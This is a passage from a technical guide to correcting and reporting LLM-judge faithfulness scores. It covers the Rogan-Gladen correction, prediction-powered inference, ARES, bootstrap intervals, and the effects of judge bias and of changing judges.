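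An even split of the 320 labels between grounded and ungrounded responses would reduce the margin from 14 points to about 11, provided the added ungrounded responses are typical of the system's errors.

The correction is useless when there are very few unsupported items. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) checks whether the titles a model recommends exist in a catalogue. For the film catalogue MovieLens, the labelled sample contained only three titles from outside the catalogue, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

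### When the rates don't apply to a new system

The correction allows the share of supported claims to differ between the labelled sample and the new answers, but it assumes that the judge's TPR and TNR are the same in both. This assumption can easily fail for faithfulness, because judges detect some kinds of error much more often than others.

Suppose a judge catches 90% of wrong amounts and 30% of dropped hedges. If 80% of a system's unsupported claims are wrong amounts and the rest are dropped hedges, the judge's TNR is 0.78. The team then fixes most of the wrong amounts, so that 80% of the remaining unsupported claims are dropped hedges, and the TNR falls to 0.42. If 10% of the new system's claims are unsupported and the TPR is 0.95, the observed score is 91.3%. Correcting that score with the old TNR gives 94.9%, which puts the share of unsupported claims at 5.1%, about half the true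 rate.

Correcting two systems' scores with the same pair of rates can favour the wrong system. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on exam questions with known answers. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate. With Mistral Large as the judge, however, Gemma was 12.7 points behind on the raw scores and 33.0 points behind after the shared correction (95% interval 19.4 to 49.3). The judge could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, with TPR + TNR − 1 at 0.09 for Gemma, compared with 0.38 for Qwen.

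That gap between the models was a clear warning, but the correction can fail even without such a warning. In mathematics, the difference between the two models' values was small enough to be due to chance. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind (95% interval 3.0 to 15.6), when it was actually 0.3 points ahead. Fiedler studied correctness, and one judge-model combination was very poor, so we can infer little about faithfulness from the size of these errors. The errors are still a good reason to label some answers from every system in a comparison.

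### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects for the judge's average error without estimating the TPR and TNR separately. People label a random sample of the system's claims, and the judge scores both those claims and a much larger unlabelled set. With 1 for "supported" and 0 for "unsupported", the estimate is

judge's average on the unlabelled claims − average of (judge − human) on the labelled claims

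Suppose people label 200 claims and find 180 supported. The judge accepts 162 of those 180 and 6 of the other 20, so it accepts 84% of the sample, six points below the human figure of 90%. If the judge accepts 82% of another 10,000 claims, prediction-powered inference (PPI) adds those six points and estimates that 88% are supported.

A variant called PPI++ decides how much weight to give the judge:

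human average on the labelled claims + λ × (judge's average on the unlabelled claims − judge's average on the labelled claims)

The estimator is ordinary PPI when λ is 1 and does not use the judge when λ is 0. Here, a λ of about 0.39 minimises the variance. The margins below treat the claims as independent and use the variance formulas from *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026).

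| Method | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw score | 82.0% | ±0.8 points |
| Human labels only | 90.0% | ±4.2 points |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 86.7% | ±7.8 points |
| PPI | 88.0% | ±4.8 points |
| PPI++ | 89.2% | ±3.6 points |

The raw score has by far the narrowest margin, but that margin doesn't account for the judge's errors. Ordinary PPI gives a wider margin than the 200 human labels alone, because the judge's disagreements with people vary more from claim to claim than the labels do. PPI++ gives a slightly narrower margin than the labels alone.

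#### How many labels a judge is worth

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for what the judge adds. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels,

effective number of labels = labels ÷ [1 − ρ² × (1 − labels ÷ all claims)]

In the example, ρ² is 0.24, so 200 human labels are worth about 262 when combined with the judge's. Based on simulations, Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 and considers a judge below 0.2 not worth using. The FACTS validation counts imply a ρ² of 0.09 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.12 for GPT-5. With GPT-5 as the judge, 100 human labels would be worth at most about 113. To estimate one system's overall rate, a team with a judge this weak might as well use the human labels alone.

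A team must also keep the labels used for the estimate separate from any it used to improve the judge's prompt. Otherwise the judge will look more accurate on the labelled claims than it is on the rest, and the correction will be too small.

#### ARES

*ARES* (Saad-Falcon, Potts and colleagues, 2023) applies PPI to RAG. It generates questions and answers from the document collection, including deliberately wrong ones, and uses them to train three small judges. The judges assess whether the passage is relevant, whether the answer is faithful to it, and whether the answer addresses the question. PPI then corrects their scores using at least 150 human-labelled examples.

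On two datasets labelled with Rashkin and colleagues' definition of support, ARES estimated the share of supported answers at 47.8% and 83.5%. The true shares were 45.8% and 85.9%. On the first dataset, the judge was right about only 62.5% of individual answers, so an estimate can be close even when many verdicts are wrong. But each estimate also used 200 human labels, and an estimate from those labels alone would usually be within five to seven points of the true share, so these two close results are weak evidence that the judge added much.

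ARES also ranked nine artificial systems more accurately with 300 human labels in total than another method did with 150 labels per system. That test covered relevance, not faithfulness. Sharing labels across systems is risky because, as Lee and colleagues show, PPI becomes biased when the proportion of supported answers differs between the labelled sample and the answers being scored, even if the judge's TPR and TNR are the same for both. The Rogan-Gladen correction stays valid in that case.

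Chen and colleagues prove that PPI has lower variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction in large samples when the labels are a random sample of the answers being scored. PPI++ is the better choice for a team that can label each system's answers. A team that has to reuse old labels can use the Rogan-Gladen correction if it has checked that the judge's two rates are similar for the new system.

### Comparing two systems

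Both systems should answer the same questions, because some questions are harder than others for any system. Suppose System A gives a fully supported answer to 150 of 200 questions and System B to 140. If they had answered different sets of questions, the five-point difference would have a 95% margin of 8.7 points. When they answer the same questions, only the questions where their results differ contribute to the difference. If A alone passes 20 and B alone passes 10, the margin falls to 5.3 points. This is still larger than the difference, so the systems could be equally good.

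Claims from one answer often depend on the same passage, so counting them as independent makes the margin too small. A bootstrap avoids this by resampling whole questions:

1. Draw as many questions as the test contains, at random and with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. For each question drawn, keep all the claims from both systems' answers.
3. Recalculate the difference between the systems, and repeat several thousand times.
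4. Take the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

The interval for corrected scores also has to include the uncertainty in the judge's error rates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this for estimates of how often two reviewers of a scientific paper make the same point. In each of 10,000 rounds, the software resamples whole papers, draws new values for the judge's two rates from distributions based on the labelled sample, and reapplies the Rogan-Gladen formula.

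Bootstrap confidence intervals are unreliable for small test sets. When Arawjo compared eight prompts on 20 items, intervals that should have contained the true difference 95% of the time did so only 88% of the time. Other common versions of the bootstrap also produced intervals that were too narrow in simulations with around 50 items.

#### Why high agreement is not enough

A judge can agree well with people overall and still favour one system. Arawjo gives an example with 860 student essays on four topics, scored by a panel of six LLMs. On a random sample of 30 essays per topic, the panel's agreement with people was substantial, with a weighted kappa of 0.66. A standard test on the panel's scores found a difference between the topics that would arise by chance about twice in 10,000 times, but the human scores for all 860 essays showed no significant difference. The panel had rated essays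 on one topic too generously and those on another slightly too harshly. After a PPI correction, the difference in the panel's scores was no longer significant.

The example concerns writing quality, but the same thing can happen with faithfulness if one system's errors are harder to detect. In Arawjo's simulations of yes/no verdicts, even a judge with a kappa of 0.81 could produce a false finding about 37% of the time when it was strongly biased. A team comparing two systems should therefore label both systems' answers to the same random set of questions and use those labels to correct the judge's estimate of the difference between the systems.

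#### Using more than one judge

Adding judges helps less than one might expect because they often make the same mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested this on LLMBar, a set of difficult pairs of responses. A single verdict from Qwen3 1.7B was right 46.3% of the time, and a majority vote of five verdicts was right 48.2%. Panels of different models also gained less than they would have if their errors had been independent.

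Consistent verdicts across repeated runs can also hide a judge's bias. Norman and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the FACTS judges, gave almost the same verdicts each time it compared the same pairs of responses, but clearly favoured responses in one of the two positions.

Averaging two judges' scores, as FACTS Grounding does to limit favouritism, averages their TPRs and TNRs, so neither rate can exceed the higher of the two judges' rates. Reports should also include each judge's scores so readers can see whether a ranking depends on one judge.

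#### Changing the judge

In their July 2026 study, Yang and colleagues also tested whether newer or larger judges are more accurate. They compared four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 model, mostly on choosing the better of two responses. Only two of the 18 upgrades from one model to the next brought a clear gain, both from the smallest Qwen3 model to the second smallest. No judge was best on all four datasets. Most of the labels record preferences, so the results provide little evidence about which model would best judge whether documents support an answer.

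On the FACTS validation set, Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 76.6% of the 320 responses and GPT-5 accepted 64.1%, so switching between these judges would move the faithfulness score by 12.5 points without any change in the answers. In Mohammadi's pilot, changing the judge removed the apparent difference between two models.

A team should use the same version of the judge for every system it compares. If it has to replace that version, it should run the old and new judges on the same stored answers, measure the new judge's error rates and rescore any earlier results it still wants to compare.

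It should also keep the judge's raw output. When pairs of judges debated their verdicts in one of Yang and colleagues' experiments, accuracy rose by up to 31.7 points. But the software counted an unreadable first verdict as a vote for response A and didn't record how often this happened, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the debate.

### What a published score should state

- What the score counts (claims or whole answers), which text the judge checked them against, how refusals count and how many questions the test contains.
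- The judge's exact version, prompt and settings, with the number of unreadable verdicts and how the software counted them.
- How the team chose the labelled sample, which systems it came from, how well the human labellers agreed, and whether anyone used those labels to tune the judge.
- The judge's TPR and TNR for each system, with the number of supported and unsupported items behind them.
- The raw score, the corrected score, the correction method and a 95% interval that includes the uncertainty in the judge's error rates.
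- For a comparison, the difference between the systems on the same questions, its interval, and how many other systems or settings the team tried.
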